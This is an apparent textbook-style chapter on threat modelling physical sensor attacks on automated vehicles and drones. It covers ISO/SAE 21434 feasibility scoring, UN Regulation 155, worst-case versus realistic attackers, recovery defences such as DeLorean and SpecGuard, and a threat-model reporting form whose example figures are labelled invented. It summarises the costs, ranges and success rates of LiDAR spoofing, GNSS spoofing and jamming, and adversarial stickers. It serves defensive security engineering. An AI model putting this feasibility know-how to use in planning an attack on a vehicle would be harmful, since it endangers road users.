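| Specialist expertise | Layman (0); proficient (3); expert (6); multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the target | Public (0); restricted (3); confidential (7); strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited (0); easy (1); moderate (4); difficult (10) |
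| Equipment | Standard (0); specialised (4); bespoke (7); multiple bespoke (9) |

A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. The manufacturer then combines this grade with the severity of the possible harm to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. If an attack has several steps, its expertise rating is set by the step that needs the most expertise, according to *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020). If several attacks lead to the same harm, the standard suggests using the rating of the most feasible one.

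*PSP Framework* (2023) argues that the standard's fixed weights may produce misleading results. Breier and Hou point out that the standard offers these weights only as examples, so an organisation can choose its own, although its ratings will then be hard to compare with anyone else's. Published tables also differ; for example, *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives 10 points for an attack that takes up to six months, instead of 17. Analysts should therefore state which table they use.

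The standard's two other example methods are less useful for sensor attacks. Breier and Hou show that both give every attack requiring physical access a very low feasibility rating, even if the attack is easy. Neither method has an obvious category for someone who shines a laser at a car from the roadside without touching it.

### One LiDAR attack, two attackers

The table rates the roadside attack in which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues hid a pedestrian from an approaching car's LiDAR. The points are illustrative.

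| Factor | Team that invents the attack | Team that copies the published method |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over 6 months: 19 | Up to 1 month: 4 |
| Expertise | Multiple experts: 8 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 35, very low | 18, medium |

The inventors need experts in optics, electronics and perception software, and have to work out which approaches fail. The copiers can skip most of that work, but still need an expert to assemble and align the device. Both teams can buy the LiDAR and measure it, so they need no confidential information. Anyone can stand beside a public road, but each car is within reach for only a few seconds, so the window of opportunity is moderate.

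Elapsed time accounts for 15 of the 17 points of difference between the two totals. The device, the car and the road are the same in both cases, so publishing an attack can by itself raise its feasibility rating from very low to medium.

Breier and Hou found a similar effect for an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a car computer's software checks. With unlimited access to the computer, the first attacker scored 27 points (very low feasibility) and a follower scored 11 (high feasibility). They recommend using the follower's rating unless evidence shows that the groundwork must be repeated for each new unit, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade and attack methods spread in that time.

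Assessors who certify smart cards rate the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it. ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction, but a LiDAR study can still report a total for each. The total for discovery helps readers judge who could have carried out the attack before it was published, and the total for repetition helps them decide whether to defend against it now.

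### Where raters disagree

Two competent raters could easily disagree about the copying team's ratings. The next table shows how the original total of 18 changes when one rating is changed at a time.

| Changed rating | Possible reason | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Time: up to 6 months (17) | Building and testing the device takes longer than a month | 31, very low |
| Expertise: proficient (3) | The paper explains enough for a competent engineer | 15, medium |
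| Knowledge: restricted (3) | The attacker needs unpublished details of the car's software | 21, low |
| Window: easy (1) | Any passing car will do | 15, medium |
| Window: difficult (10) | The attacker wants one particular car, which passes once | 24, low |
| Equipment: bespoke (7) | Nobody sells a complete spoofer that tracks a car | 21, low |

Time has the largest effect because the scale jumps from 4 to 17 points at one month. A few extra days that push the estimate past one month can therefore turn a medium rating into a very low one. The earlier cost example assumed a single engineer would need six months to repeat the work, which would put the attack in the very low band. A rater who chose both "proficient" and "easy" would instead get 12 points, which is high feasibility.

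The two window ratings differ because they assume different goals. An attacker who wants to cause any crash can wait for the next car, while one who wants to hurt a particular person may get only one chance. Breier and Hou cite industry researchers who found that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently. Analysts will probably disagree less if they first agree on the attacker's goal.

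Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras, changed three of the five factors to make the method fit:

- They dropped elapsed time, because most of the attacks exploit hardware characteristics, which they say distorts its meaning.
- They replaced the window of opportunity with the distance at which researchers had tested the attack. An attack from tens of metres away gets 0 points and one from a few centimetres gets 10.
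- They gave grey-box knowledge 5 points, a value that the standard's table does not contain.

The modified scheme keeps the original thresholds but drops elapsed time, which reduces the highest possible total from 57 to 38. This makes attacks look more feasible. Dropping elapsed time also removes most of the difference between inventing an attack and copying it. If its coarse timing counts as grey-box knowledge and its range as under 100 metres, the LiDAR attack would score 17 points for the inventors and 15 for the copiers, both of which are rated medium.

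Rating by distance accounts for range, which the standard's table omits. But an attacker with a long range may still have little time. A car at 60 kilometres per hour covers 100 metres in 6 seconds, and this scheme would score that as unlimited opportunity.

An assumption about what the attacker knows can affect several factors at once. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) compares two attackers who falsify a car's lane position on its internal network. One has confidential design data and scores 21 points (low feasibility). The other learns the car's normal behaviour from recorded network traffic and scores 8 (high feasibility). In simulation, both moved the car about 1.25 metres off course, enough to leave its lane. Of the 13-point difference, 7 points come from the knowledge factor and 3 each from time and expertise.

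A rater who assumes that an attack needs inside knowledge should check whether measurements could replace that knowledge. The study's totals do not apply to a roadside attacker, because both of its attackers already had access to the car's internal network.

Some attacks can be compared without assigning points. In Breier and Hou's terms, one attack dominates another if it can cause at least the same harm and requires no more of any of the five factors. For example, someone who wants to make a car stop on a quiet street could leave a cardboard box in the road. This takes far less skill and equipment than making a LiDAR detect a fake wall, and no more time, knowledge or access. If the harm is the same, defending against the LiDAR attack would do little to protect the car. A box would not help someone who wants to hide a pedestrian, so an attack that does this still needs its own rating.

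### What the points leave out

Breier and Hou state that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation of feasibility. The five factors describe what an attacker has to invest but barely reflect how well the attack works. Two attacks could both score 18 points even if one works at 2 metres on a dry day and the other at 100 metres in rain. Aiming also counts only where it requires more expertise or better equipment.

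The rating partly covers the probability of success for attacks on hardware that the attacker owns, because an unreliable method takes longer. One attack that Breier and Hou reviewed took about 300,000 attempts, but the researchers completed them in roughly three days. A roadside attacker gets far fewer tries, so a low success rate can make an attack impractical without adding any points to its rating.

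The total also does not show how many vehicles are vulnerable. GNSS jamming needs little skill or equipment, so it would probably rate as highly feasible, but none of the drone logs Kim and colleagues examined met all the conditions for jamming to cause a crash.

Adding points for these missing factors would make the total harder to interpret. An attack that works on one vehicle model in a thousand matters little to a national regulator, but a great deal to a company whose whole fleet consists of that model. It is more useful to report the following beside the rating:

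- the tested range and speed
- the weather and road conditions
- the success rate per attempt, with the failure rate when there is no attack
- the share of vehicles that meet the attack's prerequisites

The standard's risk calculation also doesn't reflect how hard an attack is to detect. In ud din and Ahmed's simulation, it gave the maximum risk value of 5 to their stealthy attack and to four cruder ones. But no monitor raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of samples during the stealthy attack, while at least one monitor raised an alarm on 66% to 100% of samples during each cruder attack.

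They propose reducing the risk value according to how much of the attack the best monitor flags:

R = 1 + I × F × E.

I is the impact, F is the feasibility, and E is the share of attacked samples that the best monitor misses. The stealthy attack scores 4.91, and the cruder attacks score from 1.00 to 2.35.

This separates the attacks well, but E does not measure whether the vehicle stays safe. If a monitor flags 10% of the samples, the attack keeps 90% of its original weight, even if the first alarm is enough for the vehicle to stop safely. An attack flagged in every sample gets the lowest score, although detecting jamming does not restore the lost data. A better measure would be how often the vehicle detects the attack and responds safely in time.

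### The University of California's ranking

Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate which physical attacks on vehicle perception people are most likely to use in real life. They reviewed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023, sorted the attacks into eight types and identified seven relevant factors:

- the attacker's knowledge
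- effectiveness
- robustness to conditions such as weather and light
- ease of deployment
- stealth
- cost
- whether researchers tested a component, a simulation or a whole vehicle

This list covers much of what the attack-potential method leaves out, but the published ranking uses only three of its factors: deployment, stealth and cost. Each factor is scored 1, 2/3 or 1/3, where 1 is most favourable to the attacker, and the final score is the product of the three.

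| Attack | Ease of deployment | Stealth | Low cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of a real object, such as a person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch or sticker on an object | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage over a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
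| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

The general pattern is plausible, since putting up a poster is easier than aiming a laser at a moving car. Chakraborty and Chen note that laser equipment can cost around $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to people on the street.

The exact order is much less reliable. Chakraborty and Chen chose the values subjectively and say that measuring them would require a user study. If the cost of a 3D object were medium instead of high, its score would double to 0.67 and tie for second place. They also rate sound attacks as more expensive than electromagnetic ones, but Xiao and colleagues found that radiated interference often requires equipment worth over $10,000.

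The scores are also not probabilities, although the formula is written as if they were. Chakraborty and Chen multiply the probabilities of an attack given each factor, reasoning that the factors act independently, but independence does not justify multiplying them. If an attacker has a 50% chance of using an attack and none of the three factors changes it, the true probability is still 50%, but the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

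Leaving out effectiveness may matter most, because an attacker would presumably care whether the attack works. On the four commercial cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested, stickers hid traffic signs in only 6.67% of combinations. Multiplying the patch's score by that rate would reduce it from 0.67 to about 0.04, the same score as a laser attack that always worked. Those tests covered only hiding traffic signs, so 6.67% is not a fair rate for every patch.

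### What UN Regulation 155 requires

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types where it applies. Fifty-eight parties applied it in 2023 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2023). A manufacturer needs a management system that covers cybersecurity during development, production and use. According to the paraphrase in The Art of Service's *UNECE WP.29 R155*, the manufacturer must also identify the critical elements of each vehicle type and assess the risks exhaustively, including those from the surroundings and external systems. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the process in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* as an audit of the manufacturer's management system, with interviews.

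Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that the assessment has to consider. Three of the entries reproduced by Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues, in *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, concern sensors:

- **Spoofed messages, including GNSS messages.** The vehicle must verify that the messages it receives are authentic and unaltered.
- **Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors.** The manufacturer must apply security controls to systems that have remote access.
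- **Physical manipulation.** Examples include replacing a sensor with an unauthorised one and using a magnet to falsify the reading of a gearbox sensor.

The first requirement is hard to meet with GPS alone, because its signals lack authentication. An amendment in force since January 2024 improved the regulation's explanations and examples of spoofing, so the current wording may differ. The countermeasure for interference suits a remote key better than a LiDAR, which has to accept outside light to work.

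None of these entries specifies the attacker's distance, equipment or success rate. A manufacturer therefore has to choose those assumptions itself and defend them to the auditor.

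## Deciding how strong an attacker to test against

A manufacturer can test against the demonstrated or worst-case attackers that Kim and colleagues compared, or against recorded attackers, who have caused real incidents.

| Attacker | Example | If the vehicle stays safe | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | GNSS jamming across a region | It copes with something that already happens | The operator has a problem now |
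| Demonstrated | Roadside laser that hides a pedestrian from a LiDAR | It resists that method under those conditions | Someone with similar equipment could probably repeat the attack |
| Worst-case | False readings from every gyroscope | It also resists weaker attacks of the same kind | The design depends on that sensor, but perhaps nobody can carry out the attack |

The three do not form a simple scale from weak to strong. The operator of a military jammer is a recorded attacker, yet can transmit far more power than the equipment in most experiments. The same operator may know nothing about the vehicles the jammer affects.

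### What recorded attackers have done

GNSS interference is the best-documented attack on vehicle sensors. EASA marked only six of the 43 regions on its November 2026 list for spoofing, so most of the interference was probably jamming. The list shows where interference occurs but doesn't count the drones or cars affected. Operators who fly in those regions still need to know what a drone does without GNSS for a whole flight.

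Reports of individual attacks are harder to interpret. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) says that an Iranian cyber-warfare unit brought down an American surveillance drone in 2011 by spoofing its GPS. That account comes from the Iranian side, and nobody has independently confirmed it. The paper also mentions a 2013 case in which false GPS signals steered a yacht off course, but that was a demonstration by researchers.

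Interference with robotaxis has been much cruder. In San Francisco in 2023, activists from a group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis, which stopped and waited for someone to remove the cones. The activists needed no knowledge of the software.

There appear to be no public reports of anyone maliciously spoofing a vehicle's LiDAR or camera outside an experiment. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. They found no incident caused by an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model fail. Their search covered AI in general and dates from 2022, so it is weak evidence about vehicles today.

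Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove such attacks never happen. Proof would be especially hard to get for robots without signed logs, because investigators could mistake a spoofed reading for an ordinary fault.

### The case for the worst case

Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should be effective even if the attacker knows exactly how it works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883 and underlies modern cryptography. A designer may still keep small secrets, such as encryption keys, if they are easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system.

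A LiDAR that picks a new random delay for every pulse meets both of these conditions, because an old value is useless to an attacker. A gyroscope's resonant frequency meets neither, because an attacker can buy the same chip and measure it, and the owner can change it only by replacing the chip.

Attackers also improve over time. Researchers have spoofed the LiDAR of a fast-moving car, although Monteuuis and colleagues doubted in 2018 that anyone could. Jin and colleagues made their electromagnetic attack far cheaper within a single study. Cars stay in use for years, so a test against today's cheapest attacks could soon be out of date.

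One test against a strong attacker can also cover many weaker ones. Let A and B be the sets of attacks available to two attackers, and let L be the harm an attack causes. If B includes every attack in A, then

max L over A ≤ max L over B.

If one attacker can do everything another can, a vehicle that survives every attack by the stronger attacker also survives every attack by the weaker one. For example, a defence that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box attacker with the same physical abilities. This does not hold if each attacker can do something the other cannot. A drone that survives a white-box attack on its GPS may still crash when a poorly informed attacker disturbs its gyroscope.

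*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) warns readers about papers in which a defence does better against a strictly stronger attacker, a result it calls hardness inversion. This usually means that the stronger attack was badly designed, since the stronger attacker could always have copied the weaker one.

Worst-case tests can also reveal rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million such trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who searches for it might find it much sooner.

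### The case for realism

Gilmer and colleagues argue that much of the research on defences addresses no real security problem. In more than fifty papers, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, such as a photo, and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, but found no convincing example.

The best-known example in "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" is a stop sign. An attacker who wants cars to miss the sign could design a subtle pattern, but this takes expertise and may not work on a particular car. They could also knock the sign over, which takes no expertise, works in any light and already happens. Cars have to cope with fallen signs because the wind blows some down. A classifier that resists subtle patterns but misreads ordinary signs more often could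 make a car less safe.

Apruzzese and colleagues studied what attackers do in practice. A security company gave them about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that its phishing detector could not classify with confidence. Most were simply unlike the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that had been known for decades. They found no evidence that attackers had used gradients, which white-box attackers calculate to search for a model's weaknesses.

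They also argue that researchers do a poor job of measuring the time and money an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first. An attack with fewer queries can therefore take longer. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine-learning models, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

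Phishing is an imperfect comparison because a phisher can try thousands of pages at little cost and earns money when one works, while a roadside attacker may get one try and no money. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. The phishing evidence supports the general claim that attackers prefer cheap methods, but it cannot show what a saboteur or a hostile state would do to a vehicle.

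Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024), in *Crash Course*, apply the realism argument to automated vehicles. They reviewed 14 papers on attacks and identified four common requirements:

- **The model's parameters.** Manufacturers guard these closely.
- **The model's output.** The attacker would need their own copy of the vehicle's recognition system to query.
- **Direct control of the model's input.** This takes a way into the vehicle's internal network.
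- **An object on the road.** The attacker has to know the target's route and cope with changing conditions.

They recommend that manufacturers keep their models secret until effective defences exist, although they acknowledge that this is security by obscurity.

Testing against a worst-case attacker can also make a system look weaker than it is. In Kim and colleagues' study, none of the PX4 logs met the conditions for a crash from GNSS spoofing under the demonstrated attack, but 61% did under the worst-case attack.

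### Where each argument runs out

Secrecy seems to hinder attackers, since stickers designed on public models hid signs from commercial cars in only 2 of 30 combinations. But a leaked model or a purchased car could remove that protection, and the manufacturer could not restore it quickly. A manufacturer can keep its model secret and still test the car as if the model were public.

Judgements about what is realistic can also be wrong. Marchiori and colleagues consider sensor manipulation difficult because it requires physical access to the vehicle, but the roadside LiDAR attacks did not require that access.

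Testing against a worst-case attacker is useful only if some design can pass. If an attacker fully controls every sensor, the vehicle has no accurate information about its surroundings, and no software can reliably keep it safe. Every design would fail, so the test could not show which was better. Gilmer and colleagues therefore want threat models in which neither the attacker nor the defender always wins, and Carlini and colleagues call for reasonable limits on the attacker.

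The two papers, which share an author, Ian Goodfellow, disagree less than they first appear to. Carlini and colleagues concede that tests with tiny image changes do not match real threats, but defend them on the grounds that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. That inference is doubtful for physical sensors, because a digital attack can change each pixel separately and there may be no sticker or laser that produces the same image in a moving car's camera.

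The realism argument also has a gap, because a simple attack may not achieve what the attacker wants. A cone that stops a taxi cannot make it hit a pedestrian, and neither can a cardboard box in the road. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack may also go unnoticed for longer and be easier to deny. Even so, considering the simple attack can lead to a better defence. A car with a map showing where to expect a stop sign could respond safely whether someone had knocked the sign over or hidden it with a sticker.

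### Two recovery methods with different attackers

Early work on robots often assumed that some sensors would stay accurate. Guo and colleagues assumed an attacker could corrupt several sensors but not all. Their detector compared readings with the robot's predicted motion and worked on a small robot as long as one of its three sensors was accurate. A simple majority vote would have failed if two of the three gave matching false readings.

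Two 2024 papers with the same lead author, Pritam Dash, make different assumptions about how many types of sensor an attacker can disturb. Both describe defenses meant to keep a drone or rover on its mission after it detects an attack. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) assumes a white-box attacker who can disturb only one type, because disturbing several on a moving vehicle is difficult. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can disturb any number of types.

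The second paper's method, DeLorean, first identifies the sensors under attack. It then replaces their readings with estimates based on the vehicle's earlier states and keeps using the other sensors. The researchers compared it with two older methods. PID-Piper uses a learned model to correct the motor commands, while LQR-O assumes every sensor is under attack and ignores them all.

The table gives results from simulated vehicles. A mission succeeded if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling. Delay is the increase in mission time.

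| Sensor types attacked | PID-Piper success | LQR-O success | DeLorean success | LQR-O delay | DeLorean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 14.5% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 100% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0% | 84% | 100% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 0% | 82% | 88% | 12.4% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 0% | 82% | 82% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

A study that attacked only one type of sensor at a time would have found the same success rate for PID-Piper and DeLorean. When two types were attacked at once, PID-Piper failed in 80% of missions.

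A designer can test against the worst-case attack without making the vehicle respond to every attack as if it were the worst case. LQR-O always responds that way. When researchers falsified the GPS and accelerometer readings of a real drone, LQR-O ignored sensors that were still accurate, and the drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 and landed 15 metres from its destination.

The attacker in this study is very powerful. The researchers added the false readings in software and assumed a range of 200 metres for every type of sensor, about 26 times the longest demonstrated range for disturbing motion sensors with sound.

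SpecGuard trains a controller to follow mission rules during an attack, such as avoiding obstacles and staying inside a boundary. In simulation, with one type of sensor under attack, it recovered the vehicle in 92% of missions and failed to prevent rule violations in 13.5% of cases. That failure rate rose to 24% when the researchers attacked GPS and the gyroscope together. The published result therefore depends on the assumption that an attacker targets only one type of sensor. That assumption is reasonable for many attackers, but the DeLorean paper cites an experiment that used sound and magnetism to disturb three types of motion and heading sensor at once.

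The *SpecGuard* study also tested DeLorean, which recovered the vehicle in about 46% of missions when one type of sensor was attacked, compared with 100% in the original study. The test conditions were harsher because vehicles had to finish within 5 metres of the target and their routes could include obstacles, which the original study had excluded. Collisions made up 81% of DeLorean's failures, or about 44% of all its missions, so obstacles probably explain most of the drop.

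However, the two studies may not have tested quite the same system. The later paper says DeLorean relies on the vehicle's original controller, while the original study used a separate recovery controller.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and then designs an attack to defeat it. Carlini and colleagues call tests against such attackers the most important part of a paper on a defence. Researchers tuned existing attacks to beat earlier defences, so if those attacks fail against a new defence, that is only weak evidence that it works.

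In LiDAR research, for example, pulse fingerprinting on the Hesai XT32 blocked the first removal attack, but researchers then overcame the fingerprinting with the version that uses coarse timing.

DeLorean's stored history is an obvious target for an adaptive attacker. The system saves the vehicle's states in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, which is meant to be long enough for its detector to catch a gradual attack. If an attack goes unnoticed for a whole window, the saved history contains false data.

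Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on a simulated drone. The detector caught random errors in time. Gradually increasing errors and intermittent errors both corrupted the history, but moved the drone only 3.28 and 2.1 metres off course, respectively, and the drone still recovered.

These results are encouraging, but three patterns on one simulated drone cover only a small part of what an attacker could try. Also, recovery starts only after an alarm. The gradually increasing error triggered an alarm after 15 seconds, but a slower drift, like the one Khazraei and colleagues simulated, might not.

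SpecGuard's threat model includes an attacker who optimises the attack for maximum effect, but its main experiments add constant or steadily changing errors to the sensor readings. An attacker with full knowledge could search for the errors that the trained controller handles worst. The 92% recovery rate is therefore better evidence of how well SpecGuard handles these fixed patterns than of how well it would handle the attacker in its threat model.

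In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated jamming with less predictable timing than known attacks, but tested it on a real LiDAR against an existing attack. Their defence examines the raw light signal before the LiDAR reduces it to points. A jammer's pulses reach several receivers in the same pattern, while genuine echoes differ according to the objects they hit.

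The network recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary scenes and 73% while driving. These results are good evidence that the defence works against current jammers, but weaker evidence that it would work against an attacker who knows which differences the network relies on and tries to remove them.

Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a defence that fails against an adaptive attacker may still be worth having if it stops attackers with limited knowledge, who are more common. Fingerprinting on the XT32, for example, still blocks the cruder attack. The developer should claim protection only against the attacks the defence stops.

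### Full knowledge with realistic physical limits

For most robustness studies, the best choice is an attacker who knows the whole design but has only the physical abilities shown in experiments, plus a margin for improvement. Knowledge of the design is easy to copy, and a company cannot take it back after a leak. Physical improvements are easier to estimate, for example from the extra power needed for a longer range. The margin should be larger for hardware that will stay in use for years than for software that the manufacturer can update.

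A company testing a delivery drone could start by switching off the GNSS receiver for a whole flight, since widespread jamming already occurs. It could then model an attacker who has the drone's code and settings and can spoof GPS or disturb a motion sensor from a realistic distance. In simulation, it could also corrupt each type of sensor completely, and then each pair of types, to find out which failures cause a crash. If corrupting all the gyroscopes crashed the drone, the company would need to find out whether anyone could do that in flight before it called the drone easy to crash.

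## Writing and reviewing the threat-model statement

A paper's threat-model statement should give enough detail for readers to judge who could carry out the attack and where. The statement "We assume a black-box attacker with commodity hardware" lacks that detail.

The term "black-box" does not specify whether the attacker lacks knowledge of the sensor, the perception model or the driving software. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for machine-learning models, notes that papers use such labels for slightly different threat models. "Commodity hardware" is also vague. Petit and colleagues used the term for equipment costing less than $60, but Sato, Suzuki and colleagues also built their roadside LiDAR spoofer from off-the-shelf components, and their full set-up cost about $13,700.

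A better version for a study of a LiDAR defence would be:

> The attacker wants the car to hit a pedestrian. They stand 2 metres from a straight, flat road and get one try per car. They own a LiDAR of the same model and know the driving software, including our defence, but cannot see the car's live data. Their equipment costs about $13,700 at 2025 prices. Earlier road tests showed that such equipment can hide a pedestrian from this LiDAR at 60 kilometres per hour. We tested the defence only in simulation, using data from a LiDAR that we attacked on a bench. We assume dry weather.

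This takes about 100 words, and the full form can go in an appendix. Some published statements are nearly as specific. Sun and colleagues specify the attacker's goal (a false car 5 to 8 metres ahead), the device's location (at the roadside or in a vehicle in front) and the LiDAR they tested.

### The form

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Goal | The change the attacker wants, and what counts as success |
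| Position and duration | Where the attacker and device are, what they can touch, and how long the sensor stays within reach |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the sensor, perception model, vehicle software and run-time state, and how they learned it |
| Equipment | Size, weight, power draw and total cost of everything used, with the date of the price |
| Conditions | Range, speed, weather and light |
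| Prerequisites | What the attack needs from the target and its surroundings, and how common that is |
| Feedback and retries | What the attacker sees after each try, and how soon they can try again |
| Basis | Measured, cited or assumed, for every entry above |

A figure is "measured" if the study itself produced it and "cited" if another named study did. Everything else is "assumed", including choices such as the attacker's goal. A figure counts as cited only under the conditions of the original study, so a range measured on a flat road is an assumption when applied to a hill.

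### A defence against a roadside LiDAR attacker

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest that a car could detect the random scatter a removal attack leaves in a LiDAR scan, and slow down. Suppose a manufacturer builds this defence. To test it, the manufacturer attacks a LiDAR on a bench, adds the recorded effect to a driving simulator, and lets its own software drive the simulated car.

The cited entries below come from the 2025 road test. The manufacturer's LiDAR is the model from that test that uses timing randomisation. The measured entries are invented.

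| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A collision with a pedestrian, counted once per approach | Assumed |
| Position | Roadside, 2 metres from the lane | Cited |
| Duration | One pass, about 5.4 seconds | Cited |
| Knowledge: sensor | Exact model; the attacker buys one to practise on | Assumed |
| Knowledge: perception model and vehicle software | Everything, including the defence, from a leak | Assumed |
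| Knowledge: run-time state | The LiDAR's position, from the infrared light it emits; no live scans | Cited |
| Cost | About $13,700, at 2025 prices | Cited |
| Size, weight and power draw | Fits in a van and runs on its battery | Assumed |
| Range and speed | Up to 110 metres and 60 km/h | Cited |
| Weather and light | Dry, day or night | Assumed |
| Prerequisites | Straight, flat road; known LiDAR height; clear line of sight; no pulse fingerprinting | Cited |
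| Share of vehicles | Every car in the manufacturer's fleet has this LiDAR | Measured |
| Feedback and retries | Sees whether the car slows; one try per car | Assumed |
| Effect on the LiDAR | Recorded on a bench, 10 metres from the device | Measured |
| Collisions in 50 simulated approaches | 0 with no attack; 46 with the attack; 3 with the attack and the defence | Measured |
| Needless slowing with no attack | Twice in 1,000 simulated kilometres | Measured |

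The last row is there because a defence can make normal driving worse. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting how well a defended system works when it is not under attack, especially if the defence rejects some inputs.

The form also describes an attacker who knows the defence, but the manufacturer tested only the published attack, which is not designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knew that the car looked for random scatter might try to remove points less conspicuously. The manufacturer should either test such an attack or change the entry to "does not know the defence".

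### A drone and false GNSS signals

In the second example, a company tests a delivery drone that has a GNSS receiver, an IMU and an optical-flow sensor. The company feeds false signals into the receiver through a cable to avoid broadcasting them. It then simulates whole flights in which the reported position slowly drifts. The measured entries are again invented.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
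| Goal | A landing more than 10 metres off target with no alarm, counted once per flight | Assumed |
| Position and range | On the ground, up to 40 metres from the drone | Cited, for a parked phone |
| Duration | 90 seconds of approach and descent | Measured |
| Knowledge: sensor | Exact receiver model, from a second-hand drone | Assumed |
| Knowledge: vehicle software | Open-source code and the fleet's settings | Assumed |
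| Knowledge: run-time state | The drone's position to within 1 metre, from a tracking camera | Assumed |
| Cost | About the price of a laptop in 2020 | Cited |
| Size, weight and power draw | Fits in a backpack and runs on a battery | Assumed |
| Speed and wind | Drone at up to 5 metres per second, wind at up to 8 | Measured, in simulation |
| Light | Daylight, which the optical-flow camera needs | Assumed |
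| Prerequisite: receiver | Accepts false signals through a cable | Measured |
| Prerequisite: takeover | The false signals replace the real ones in flight without a jump | Assumed |
| Prerequisite: take-off | No attack before the drone leaves the depot | Assumed |
| Share of vehicles | All 500 drones have the same receiver and settings | Measured |
| Feedback and retries | Sees the drone drift; one try per delivery | Assumed |
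| Off-target landings with no alarm, in 200 simulated flights | 2 with no attack; 31 with the attack | Measured |

The takeover entry is the weakest because the cable carries no real satellite signals to compete with the false ones, and the simulation starts with the takeover already complete. The test therefore measures how the drone responds to a drifting position, but not whether an attacker could cause the drift.

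The range and cost also come from different devices. Zeng and colleagues measured the 40 metres with a $223 spoofer that takes over abruptly. *Drift with Devil* gives the laptop price, which is for more capable equipment. None of those studies showed a smooth takeover of a flying drone at 40 metres for the price of a laptop, but a form without sources could easily give that impression.

Dash and colleagues make the same assumption about take-off, because their recovery system needs accurate data from before the attack. The assumption is less safe for a drone that leaves the same depot every day, since an attacker could wait outside. The company could secure the area around the depot or test an attack that starts there. Dash and colleagues also reasonably assume that the attacker cannot control the wind, but an attacker can choose a windy day.

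### A reviewer's checks

| Question | Sign that the paper fails |
|---|---|
| Could the attacker know this during the attack? | The attack uses the vehicle's live data or exact state, with no explanation of how the attacker gets it |
| Does the range apply to roads? | A distance from a stationary test supports a claim about moving traffic |
| How often does the failure happen anyway? | The paper gives success rates but no runs without the attack |
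| Does success cover a whole approach? | The only result is a percentage of single frames |
| Does the result apply to other sensors? | The conclusion refers to "LiDAR", but the experiments used one model |
| Does the cost include everything? | A signal generator, power supply or laptop appears in the set-up but not in the total |
| Could a physical signal cause this error? | The researchers edited pixels or points directly, and no experiment produces the same change with light, sound or an object |

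Guo and colleagues assume an attacker who can observe a robot's state in real time. This is plausible for malware on the robot, which their threat model includes. An outside attacker with a transmitter would have to estimate the state by watching the robot, so a study of that attacker should include the estimation error.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues compared their work with eight earlier studies that spoofed real LiDARs. None attacked from the roadside, only three had a moving target, and the longest range was 15 metres. Any claim about fast traffic based on those experiments would have been an extrapolation.

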